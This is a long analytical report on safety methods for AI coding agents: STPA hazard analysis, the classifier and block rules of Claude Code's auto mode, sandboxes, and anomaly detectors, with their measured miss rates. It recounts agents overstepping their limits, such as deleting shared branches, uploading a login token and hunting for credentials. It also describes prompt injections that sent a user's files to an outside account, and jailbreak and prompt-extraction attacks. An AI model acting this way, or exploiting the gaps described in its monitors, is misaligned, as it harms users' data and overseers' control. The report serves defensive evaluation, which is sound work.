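At Three Mile Island the high-pressure pumps worked, and they delivered too little water only because the operators turned them down. Analysts look for accidents of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They identify when an instruction could be dangerous even if every part does what it should, rather than which part might break.

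Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. Next, they examine every control action, such as an order to stop a pump, and ask whether it could cause danger in any of four ways:

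- nobody gives the order when it is needed;
- someone gives it when it is harmful;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stays in force for too long or not long enough.

Finally, they look for reasons why each of these might happen. An analyst applying the method to a reactor would ask when cutting back the emergency pumps could be harmful. One answer is during a leak that the operators do not know about. The analyst would then ask how the operators could fail to know, and might discover that the light shows the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. This is easy to see in hindsight, and an analyst in 1975 could have missed it, but the method leads to the question without requiring an earlier accident.

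Some evidence from software supports STPA. Mylius cites a pilot project in which two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's systems. In the company's own judgement, correcting these defects beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Trying the methods on AI

Since 2025, researchers have applied both STPA and probabilistic risk assessment to advanced AI. Mylius used STPA on a company's AI agent and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might have missed, including commercial pressure to delay a shutdown. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), offers prompts to help analysts identify why people might lose control of an AI system. It covers only a simple arrangement and leaves out multi-agent systems,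 self-improving systems and the problem of giving a model the right goals.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might use a coding agent on its own software. They assumed that the developer already had monitors, restricted permissions and human review, and looked for dangers that would remain.

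One possible failure is that the order to stop an agent comes too late. The safety team may recognise the danger but need approval before acting, or the warning may wait in a queue. Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive after the developer has accepted the code. Testing the model alone would not find this problem, since it depends on how quickly people and monitors respond.

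Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, they checked whether published safety policies make clear who is responsible for what, and found a named authority for expanding an AI system's use but none for restricting it. With the second, they examined how ordinary work can weaken safeguards. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its permissions, remove alarms that never catch anything and leave reviewers with more code than they can check. Each change may be reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster weakens every safeguard at once, so the safeguards, like the badly maintained pumps, cannot count as independent.

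The researchers did not rank these dangers or estimate their probabilities. They had no figures from inside a company, and there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate. They did not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice, and they acknowledge that other analysts might produce a different list. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which could have skewed the selection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such AI-assisted tools and identifies further hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

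Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues are more willing to use numbers in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They explain that fault trees do not transfer easily to AI because nobody can reliably divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also find a new way to fail while pursuing its goal.

Their framework therefore asks assessors to place each risk in a broad band, usually an order of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind it. This is more honest than giving a precise figure, and it lets others challenge a particular assumption. But the bands still depend largely on judgement, and they cannot cover a danger that nobody has listed. The framework also combines its estimates into a summary report card, which, like WASH-1400's executive summary, could mislead readers who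 treat the totals as measurements.

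## A coding agent's block rules and access limits

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of protection. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, another AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that break a list of rules. Many of the rules prohibit actions that resemble mistakes Anthropic's agents had already made. Claude Code can also run in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, and outsiders have tested it too. Researchers who analyse AI agents on paper rarely have such figures from inside a company.

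### The incident log

Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the requests by configuring a sandbox, which took effort, or by switching off the checks, which was unsafe in most situations.

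Anthropic also kept an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager" because the agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve.

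Overeager actions are easy to provoke. *SNARE* (2026) tested four coding agents with five models and found such actions in about one in five harmless tasks, although the tasks were designed to provoke them. When *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the statement of what the user had authorised from its test requests, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Agents therefore seem much better at respecting stated limits than at working out unstated ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped much less often than Claude Code and two similar agents. But frequent questions had already worn users down.

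### How auto mode decides

In the March version, an action could take one of three routes:

1. Tools that only read or search ran without review, as did actions that the user had specifically permitted.
2. Edits to files inside the project also ran without review, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
3. A classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block an action, reviewed everything else, including most commands and web requests.

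The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad decision. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. When Anthropic tried including the omitted material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer on an action and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines it again and reasons before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

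The classifier started with more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk;
- weakening security, such as turning off logging;
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an outside repository;
- avoiding review or affecting other people, such as changing a live system without approval.

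### Two incidents and their rules

In one logged incident, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. A default rule forbids the agent from changing shared resources or jobs that it did not create. The rule covers more than this incident, because it applies no matter how the agent picked the wrong job.

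In another incident, an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. The matching rule forbids scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Its wording is closer to the incident because it names a method, but an agent could do the same harm without scanning if it came across a credential by chance and used it for the wrong purpose.

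Each rule closely matches its incident, but Anthropic does not state that either incident led to its rule. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of them. The same rules can also stop an agent that an attacker has misled, since the classifier blocks the action regardless of why the agent attempts it.

There is some evidence that the rules catch repeats of past incidents. The March examples included an agent that tried to share a script through an outside service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

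### A general principle

The classifier also has instructions to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The principle is not limited to deletion, so it would also apply to the agent that overwrote a database in the invented example.

Taken literally, the principle would stop nearly all work. Someone who asks for a bug fix does not name every command the agent should run, so the agent has to choose most of them. In practice, Anthropic has the classifier apply its rules in this order:

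1. Some rules block an action even if the user wants it.
2. Other rules block an action unless something overrides them.
3. Listed exceptions can override these weaker rules.
4. So can a user who asks for exactly that action.

For example, a user who asks the agent to "force-push this branch" (replace the branch's shared history with the agent's version) has authorised a force-push, but a user who asks it to "clean up the repo" has not. Because the rules are checked first, authorisation matters mainly after a rule has matched, when it can lift the block. A harmful action that matches no rule could probably still go ahead.

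Some rules are broad enough to make up for much of this. One forbids irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which covers overwriting as well as deletion. But the list has also grown. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed about 45 kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, though the comparison with March is rough because the documentation may divide the rules differently. Some entries are specific, such as one against amending a saved change that the agent has already sent to the shared repository. Anthropic has loosened at least one rule. In March the classifier blocked sending changes directly to a project's main branch, but by November it normally allowed this.

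### Error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on real actions by its employees' agents and on invented attempts to steal data.

| Test | Cases | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

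The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The slower check reduced this to about 40, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. On the 52 overeager actions, it raised the number of misses from three or four to about nine.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes, as in Axelsson's calculation about intrusion detectors. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. Auto mode would catch about eight of these and block about 40 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be correct. False alarms matter much less here than in intrusion detection because they go to the agent instead of a tired expert, and the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

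Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to shared code without mentioning a force-push. Another rule against force-pushing would not help in such a case. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

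### What 52 cases can show

If the classifier missed nine of 52 actions, the observed miss rate, *p*, is 9/52, or 17.3%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *n* = 52, the range is 9.4% to 29.7%, so auto mode might miss anywhere from one in 11 overeager actions to almost three in ten. The same method gives 4.4% to 7.3% for the 1,000 synthetic thefts. The count of nine is approximate. The filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

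The interval accounts only for chance, and the way Anthropic collected the cases is a bigger problem. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic therefore knows about every mistake in the test set, including any that no existing rule covers, and the set cannot include a dangerous action that nobody recognised.

Suppose a share *u* of all dangerous actions belongs to kinds that nobody has recognised. If the classifier misses a share *k* of the recognised kinds and *x* of the others, its overall miss rate is

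*m* = (1 − *u*)*k* + *ux*.

The test estimates only *k*. If *k* is 17% and *u* is 10%, *m* could be anywhere from 15.3% to 25.3%, depending on *x*. If *u* is 30%, the range is 11.9% to 41.9%. Collecting another 5,000 cases in the same way would greatly improve the estimate of *k* but wouldn't help estimate *u* or *x*.

The 17% may also be slightly too low even for recognised kinds, because Anthropic used its set of overeager actions to tune the fast filter and to choose what information the classifier receives. A retrospective test, like those AV-Comparatives ran on antivirus products, would avoid this problem.

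Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, came closer to this. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But the same testers produced both sets, so many of the new attacks were probably variants of known ones, which is the mildest grade of novelty.

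OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises an independent study with worse results. The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81.0% of unauthorised actions got through, largely because the classifier does not review every kind of action. The workload was much harder than Anthropic's, and the figure is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks that other researchers had designed around possible harms, such as leaked credentials and deleted data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when an agent worked without any approval. Auto mode also completed fewer tasks safely, 44.0% compared with 57.4%. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, and the agent without approval used different surrounding software, so the results may not carry over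 to Claude. Still, auto mode reduced harm far less than Anthropic's own miss rates would suggest.

### Auto mode and human reviewers

A 17% miss rate may still be better than people achieve. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

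| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of them, so adding a typical human reviewer would have helped very little. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

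The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose project was at risk, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment also favoured the classifier by using clearly dangerous commands, whereas auto mode's typical mistake is to misjudge whether the user has agreed to something. The result is strong evidence that auto mode catches recognisable dangers better than people who approve commands out of habit, but it doesn't show whether either would notice a new kind of danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

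Data from real use also support this, though they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out harm those systems did not flag.

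### Least privilege and default denial

Access limits are based on what a program needs rather than on what might go wrong. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes two principles behind these limits. Under least privilege, each program and user has only the access the job requires. Under default denial, nobody has access to anything until someone grants it. For instance, an airline booking clerk may need to change the reservation of a passenger who calls, but does not need to print a list of everyone on the flight.

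Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that security is a negative requirement. To show that nobody can misuse a system, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Default denial reduces this burden. A list of blocked actions lets through any harmful action missing from it, whereas a list of permitted actions blocks everything else and so can stop a harmful action that nobody anticipated.

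A list of permissions also tends to get corrected through ordinary use, because if an administrator forgets to permit something necessary, the program stops working and somebody complains. If the administrator forgets to block something harmful, everything appears normal until the harm occurs, so administrators may not correct a list of prohibitions until after an incident.

### Sandboxes for agents

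Claude Code's sandbox applies both principles. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an agent that can read files but write only inside its workspace, and that has no network access by default. Because the agent can do little damage within these limits, it does not have to ask about each step, and permission requests fell by 84%.

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, has a stronger barrier because its users may not understand the commands they would have to approve. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can reach the folder the user has chosen but not the user's other files, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. An administrator can also make a folder read-only.

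Such limits are most useful when harmful instructions come from the user, as an exercise inside Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outgoing connection, would have prevented the leak without any judgement about the user's intentions. By August, Anthropic had also added such transfers to a category that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request.

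Sandboxes have drawbacks. An agent without a network connection cannot download software or consult a website, and someone has to configure each exception. When Cowork ran entirely inside its virtual machine, any failure to start the machine made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent out and kept only the execution of its code inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can export records afterwards, but they cannot watch the activity live.

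### Limits that fit the task

A simple sandbox cannot separate a good payment from a bad one if the agent needs the same tool for both. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a monthly rent payment of 1,100. The notice announces an increase of 100, so the agent should change the payment to 1,200. But an attacker may have added text to the notice asking the agent to redirect another regular payment to the attacker's account, which the agent would do with the same tool.

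CaMeL, a design whose code Google Research released in 2025, addresses this by controlling how information flows. A trusted planner first writes a program for the task. CaMeL then checks each step against capabilities that depend on where the data came from. An action must be explicitly granted, as with the capabilities of older computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder described as unforgeable tickets.

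In the rent task, however, CaMeL refused the correct payment as well as the wrong ones, probably because the new amount came from a document that an outsider could have altered. Auto mode allowed the correct payment and blocked the two wrong ones it gave a decision on.

Sharma and colleagues measured this trade-off on 97 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. They proposed thousands of actions that the tasks did not need and recorded which ones each defence would allow. The measure gives more weight to more harmful actions:

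access left open = total weight of unneeded actions allowed / total weight of unneeded actions proposed

Reading an irrelevant file has a weight of 1, making an irreversible change to the user's own data has a weight of 9, and sending money to a stranger has a weight of 27. With one action of each kind, a defence that allows only the reading leaves 1/37 of the total weight, or about 3%, unblocked, while one that allows only the payment leaves 27/37, or 73%.

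The defences in the following results all used Anthropic's Sonnet 5 model to make or prepare their decisions. Two other systems, Progent and AC4A, write permissions for each task.

| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 10% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
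| CaMeL | 9% | 86.6% | 64.9% |

CaMeL left less than a third as much unneeded access open as auto mode, but it reduced task completion by about 22 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for auto mode. Permitting only the tools each task needed, without limiting how the agent used them, would have left 36% of unneeded access open, only a little more than auto mode did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic built for coding and to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. Sharma and colleagues could also score auto mode only on actions its agent attempted.

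Progent's result suggests that limiting an agent's access need not make it much less useful. Progent starts with a list of permitted tools and arguments for the task and updates the list as the agent learns more. After the agent has found the right payment, for example, the list can shrink to that payment alone. Progent left about as much access open as CaMeL without reducing the number of completed tasks, but it ran with a different agent, and one set of tasks is not enough to show that this would hold elsewhere. AC4A left a similar amount of access open and lost far more tasks, so the quality of the permissions matters a great deal.

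### Harm within the limits

Access limits cannot prevent harm that an agent does with access it legitimately has. Cowork cannot work without a connection to Anthropic's own service, so its sandbox permitted that connection. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to send a user's files over that connection to someone else's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox was working as intended. Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a service is permission to use everything the service offers, and it restricted the connection so that the agent could use only the account for its own session.

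That repair was itself a rule written after an incident. The people who write access limits have to understand what each permission allows, and sometimes they learn this from an incident. The barrier can also have flaws. In Anthropic's experience, well-established sandboxing software held up, and the failures were in the parts it had built itself.

Access limits still allow some harmful actions, so someone or something has to judge actions individually, and the text of a command may not be enough to judge it by. A command to remove temporary files and rebuild a program can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, because its effect depends on the project's files. Wu and colleagues built a system called CAPER that runs each command in a sandbox first and records what changes. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If they go too far beyond the request,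 CAPER restores the earlier state and explains the problem to the agent.

When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with CAPER, the share of the 682 coding tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. In a separate set of tasks, where the danger was not visible in the command, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. CAPER blocked 2.0% of harmless but otherwise identical tasks. It can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so the researchers had to cut off the network while it tested a command.

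Anthropic also combines the two protections, describing auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox rather than a substitute for one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and leave the classifier to judge the rest. In the version that Anthropic documented in November 2026, a command in the sandbox starts with no network access. The agent has to name the sites it needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval opens those sites for that command only, so if the classifier wrongly approves one site, the others stay closed.

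## Anomaly detectors for AI agents

Block rules like auto mode's miss some harms, so researchers have returned to Denning's idea of learning what is normal and flagging everything else. Several new systems for AI agents are called "anomaly detectors", but some learn from examples of failures or use such examples to decide when to raise an alarm. Such a detector can score well on the kinds of failure in its examples and still miss a new kind.

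Some of the confusion arises because "anomaly" has two meanings. In intrusion detection, only unusual behaviour counts as an anomaly. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly in an agent system as anything that interrupts a task or stops the agent from completing it effectively, so every failure counts, however common it is.

### Rules learned from normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from runs in which an agent behaved normally. It records which tools the agent calls, in what order, and with what inputs and results. A company can collect all of this at the gateway between the agent and its tools, without access to the model.

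One of the two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It normally fetches a list of valid symptoms, looks up which department fits the patient's symptoms, and gets that department's checklist. TraceAegis works out this order from the recorded runs and splits each run into short units, such as the steps that lead to orthopaedics. A language model then writes a rule summarising the conditions under which each unit occurred. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics, the rule accepts either.

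TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence of calls, or if the sequence is familiar but the conditions do not match. It uses a language model instead of a numerical threshold to determine whether conditions match, for example whether "chest discomfort" is close enough to "chest pain".

The researchers collected 1,300 normal runs and constructed 300 abnormal ones for each of two agents, this one and another that handles purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences, and the other half kept a familiar order but made a wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal runs at the clinic and 280 of the 300 in purchasing. Its published scores imply false alarms on about 3% of normal runs at the clinic and 7% in purchasing. Without the rules, DeepSeek-V3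 caught 233 and 227 of the abnormal runs. In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs that the company's testers had altered.

TraceAegis's rules were written without examples of failures, so every abnormal run was new to the detector. But the researchers built those runs to break the two conditions that TraceAegis checks. It would probably miss an agent that calls the usual tools in the usual order but does damage through some detail the rules leave out. Both agents also follow a fixed workflow, which makes their normal behaviour unusually easy to describe.

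### Scores from activity logs

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors systems in which several agents work together. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal logs rebuilds similar logs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as an anomaly score. One autoencoder receives 35 measurements of each agent's work, such as its duration and the number of failed tool calls. A second receives a numerical representation of what the agents wrote, and a third combines the two.

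The researchers trained these networks on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. They set the alarm threshold using another 200 runs, half of which contained the kind of failure they were about to test. They chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The final test used 200 different runs with the same kind of failure. A company could not tune LumiMAS's threshold this way for a failure nobody has seen, because it would have no examples of that failure.

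The combined detector's results varied a great deal:

| Kind of failure | Failures caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request (average of three types) | 84% | 24% |
| Invented answers | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% | 65% |

If the three types of malicious request are counted separately, the detector caught 77% of failures and flagged 27% of normal runs on average. For the tampered database, it did slightly worse than guessing. A version that combined the two kinds of data at an earlier stage caught 82% of those failures but still flagged 38% of normal runs.

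LumiMAS can also pass its alarms to a language model that dismisses those it classifies as harmless, which cut false alarms by about 60% on average. The model chooses between "benign" and five listed types of failure, so this step also relies on known failures. When it described failures without a fixed list, it gave similar cases different names.

### Training on known mistakes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained TrajAD directly on failures, arguing that models, like people, need to see mistakes to recognise them. They took runs in which an agent had done a task well, changed one step, and had a language model continue from there. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which they paired with the originals to make a set of 63,484 runs.

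The faults belong to three listed types: failing at the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished. The researchers trained a small language model to label each run as normal or anomalous and to identify the first faulty step. The model outputs its label as text, so there is again no threshold to set.

On the 10% of the data held out for testing, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 82.5% (the share of faulty runs it caught). If both figures refer to the faulty runs, it also wrongly flagged about 17% of the normal ones. It found the exact faulty step in 53.75% of cases, while none of the four untrained models reached 10%. An answer counted only if it gave the step's number and roughly described the fault, because in early trials models had often guessed the right number without identifying the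 problem.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran what they call an out-of-distribution test, in which they trained TrajAD without tasks from simulated physical environments and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included them, but its success at finding the exact step fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This is good evidence that TrajAD can recognise a known kind of mistake in a new setting, the second of the three grades of novelty. But the same three types of mistake appeared in training and in the test, so the result is not evidence that TrajAD can recognise a new type.

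Failures collected by other people provide a more independent test. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combines an autoencoder with training on which plans suit which tasks. It caught 86% to 92% of failures in two outside collections, one from security audits and one from multi-agent systems.

### Leaving out whole kinds of failure

In an ordinary test, examples of every kind of failure appear in both the training data and the test data. A stricter test removes one kind from training, checks whether the detector still recognises it, and repeats this for each kind. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses both tests, leaving out each of seven attack families in turn for the stricter one. It treats the ordinary score as a measure of how well a detector fits the data, and the stricter score as the one that matters in use.

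Some detectors do very well on the stricter test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a filter that catches requests meant to make a model reveal its developer's confidential instructions. When each of four attack families was left out in turn, the filter caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms. But all four families have the same aim, so each may be little more than a variant of the others.

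*StepShield* (2026) tests detectors by leaving out categories of harmful agent behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model acting as judge lost 0.02 points on average, while a detector made of fixed text patterns lost 0.07 on average and 0.14 for attacks on the software supply chain. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the fixed patterns are not trained, so leaving out a category changes which runs are scored but not what the detector can recognise.

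New tools may impair detectors more than new tasks do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds that detectors performed almost as well on 35 unfamiliar tasks. When the test agents used tools that were missing from the training data, the ranking of the detectors reversed, and the thresholds chosen in training no longer worked. A company that relied on the ordinary test could therefore buy the worse detector. Randomly hiding information about tools during training prevented the reversal for one detector and nearly did so for another. The thresholds were a separate problem, since they also failed when all the inputs were familiar.

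### Attacks that change over several months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on jailbreaks in the order they appeared. Jailbreaks are requests worded to get past a chatbot's refusal to help with something harmful. The data contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. These are messages to chatbots, not actions by agents, but the study is one of the few that measure how quickly a detector goes out of date.

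A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on the labels its previous version had given to new requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as having people label every request.

Retraining worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each version of the detector to recognise most of the following week's attacks. It also required enough initial data. A detector that started with only one week of training data and was retrained monthly did no better than one that was never retrained. The data may also make the attacks seem to change more slowly than they do, because 3,000 of the jailbreaks were sampled from only 76 examples on one website, according to how popular each was at the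 time.

The second method detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. If the chatbot's answer seems harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the original question and tries it with ten other harmful questions. It raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm. At a false positive rate of 1%, this caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The retrained detector was better on familiar attacks, catching 99.8% of all jailbreaks at the same false positive rate.

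Piet and colleagues then tried both methods on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in their data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while the method based on effects caught 51% and 79%. Retraining on new cases helps only if something recognises them first, and the retrained detector missed most of these attacks.

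The second method relies on a definition of harmful answers that stays the same when the attack changes, much as behaviour blocking in antivirus software relies on what malware has to do. It is not really anomaly detection, because it doesn't look for anything unusual. It would miss harms that the definition leaves out. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could use it to discover new attacks and then add them to the other detector's training data.

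### Internal activations as a measure of normality

Some researchers measure a model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes while processing an input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model reaches its output through an unusual internal process, without having to explain that process. In principle, this could catch an agent that does something ordinary for a dangerous reason, which a log of tool calls would not reveal.

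Researchers cannot easily obtain models that have become deceptive on their own, so they test these methods on models with deliberately planted behaviours, such as a harmful response to a secret phrase. They hope the methods will also work on problems that arise naturally, but this is far from certain.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used natural failures instead. They gave a customer service agent simulated airline and retail tasks and recorded its activations just before each step. Normal means similar to the steps of successful runs. If the model has *d* activations, and activation *i* has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ in the successful runs, a step with activations *h*ᵢ has the score

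*z* = √[(1/*d*) × Σ((*h*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²].

Suppose there were only two activations, with means of 10 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. A step with activations of 14 and 4 is two standard deviations from the first mean and zero from the second, so its score is √(4/2), or about 1.4. A step with activations of 16 and 7 scores 3. The real models have thousands of activations. A run's score is the highest score among its steps, and the threshold is set so that 10% of successful runs exceed it. Calculating the scores and the threshold requires no examples of failure. By contrast, Naagarajan and Streif class Trajectory Guard as a detector that needs labelled failures.

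The main test had 660 runs, and 64 succeeded. The detector reached 79% on the same ranking score that researchers use for intrusion detectors, where guessing gives 50%. Counting the steps in each run gave 72%, so a detector can score fairly well without measuring anything about the agent's decisions. Comparing the text of the runs gave 55%, and a language model asked to judge whether each run had failed did no better than guessing.

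The main weakness is the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. When the detector flags 10% of successful runs, only 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and only 6% if one in 100 did. These figures imply that the detector catches about six failures in ten. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

The failures were all new to this detector, and nobody had constructed them to suit it. But in nearly nine out of ten, the agent had stopped before finishing, without making the goal unreachable. The detector was generally less accurate on arithmetic problems, where a failure was a confident wrong answer. The researchers warn that subtle harmful actions may need different signals to detect.

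### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

Unlike the email program that Forrest and colleagues profiled, an agent can change its behaviour whenever it gets a new task, tool or model. Solomon and colleagues measured this by giving the agents in a travel-planning application a weather-checking tool. The share of normal runs that LumiMAS flagged rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. Naagarajan and Streif found that their record of normal activations does not carry over to a different agent, so a company would have to build a new one each time it switched agents.

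A detector also can't assume that usual behavior is normal. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, more than 90% of runs failed, so a detector trained on all of them would have learned to treat failure as normal. They trained only on successful runs, which they could identify because each task had a correct final state in a database. For a job like tidying up a company's systems, it may take weeks to find out whether a run succeeded.

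The builders reply that updating a detector takes little time or data. Solomon and colleagues can retrain LumiMAS in about five minutes on a graphics processor, or in a little over an hour without one. Naagarajan and Streif report stable results with as few as five successful runs, and their method remains useful even if about 30% of the runs it treats as successful are failures.

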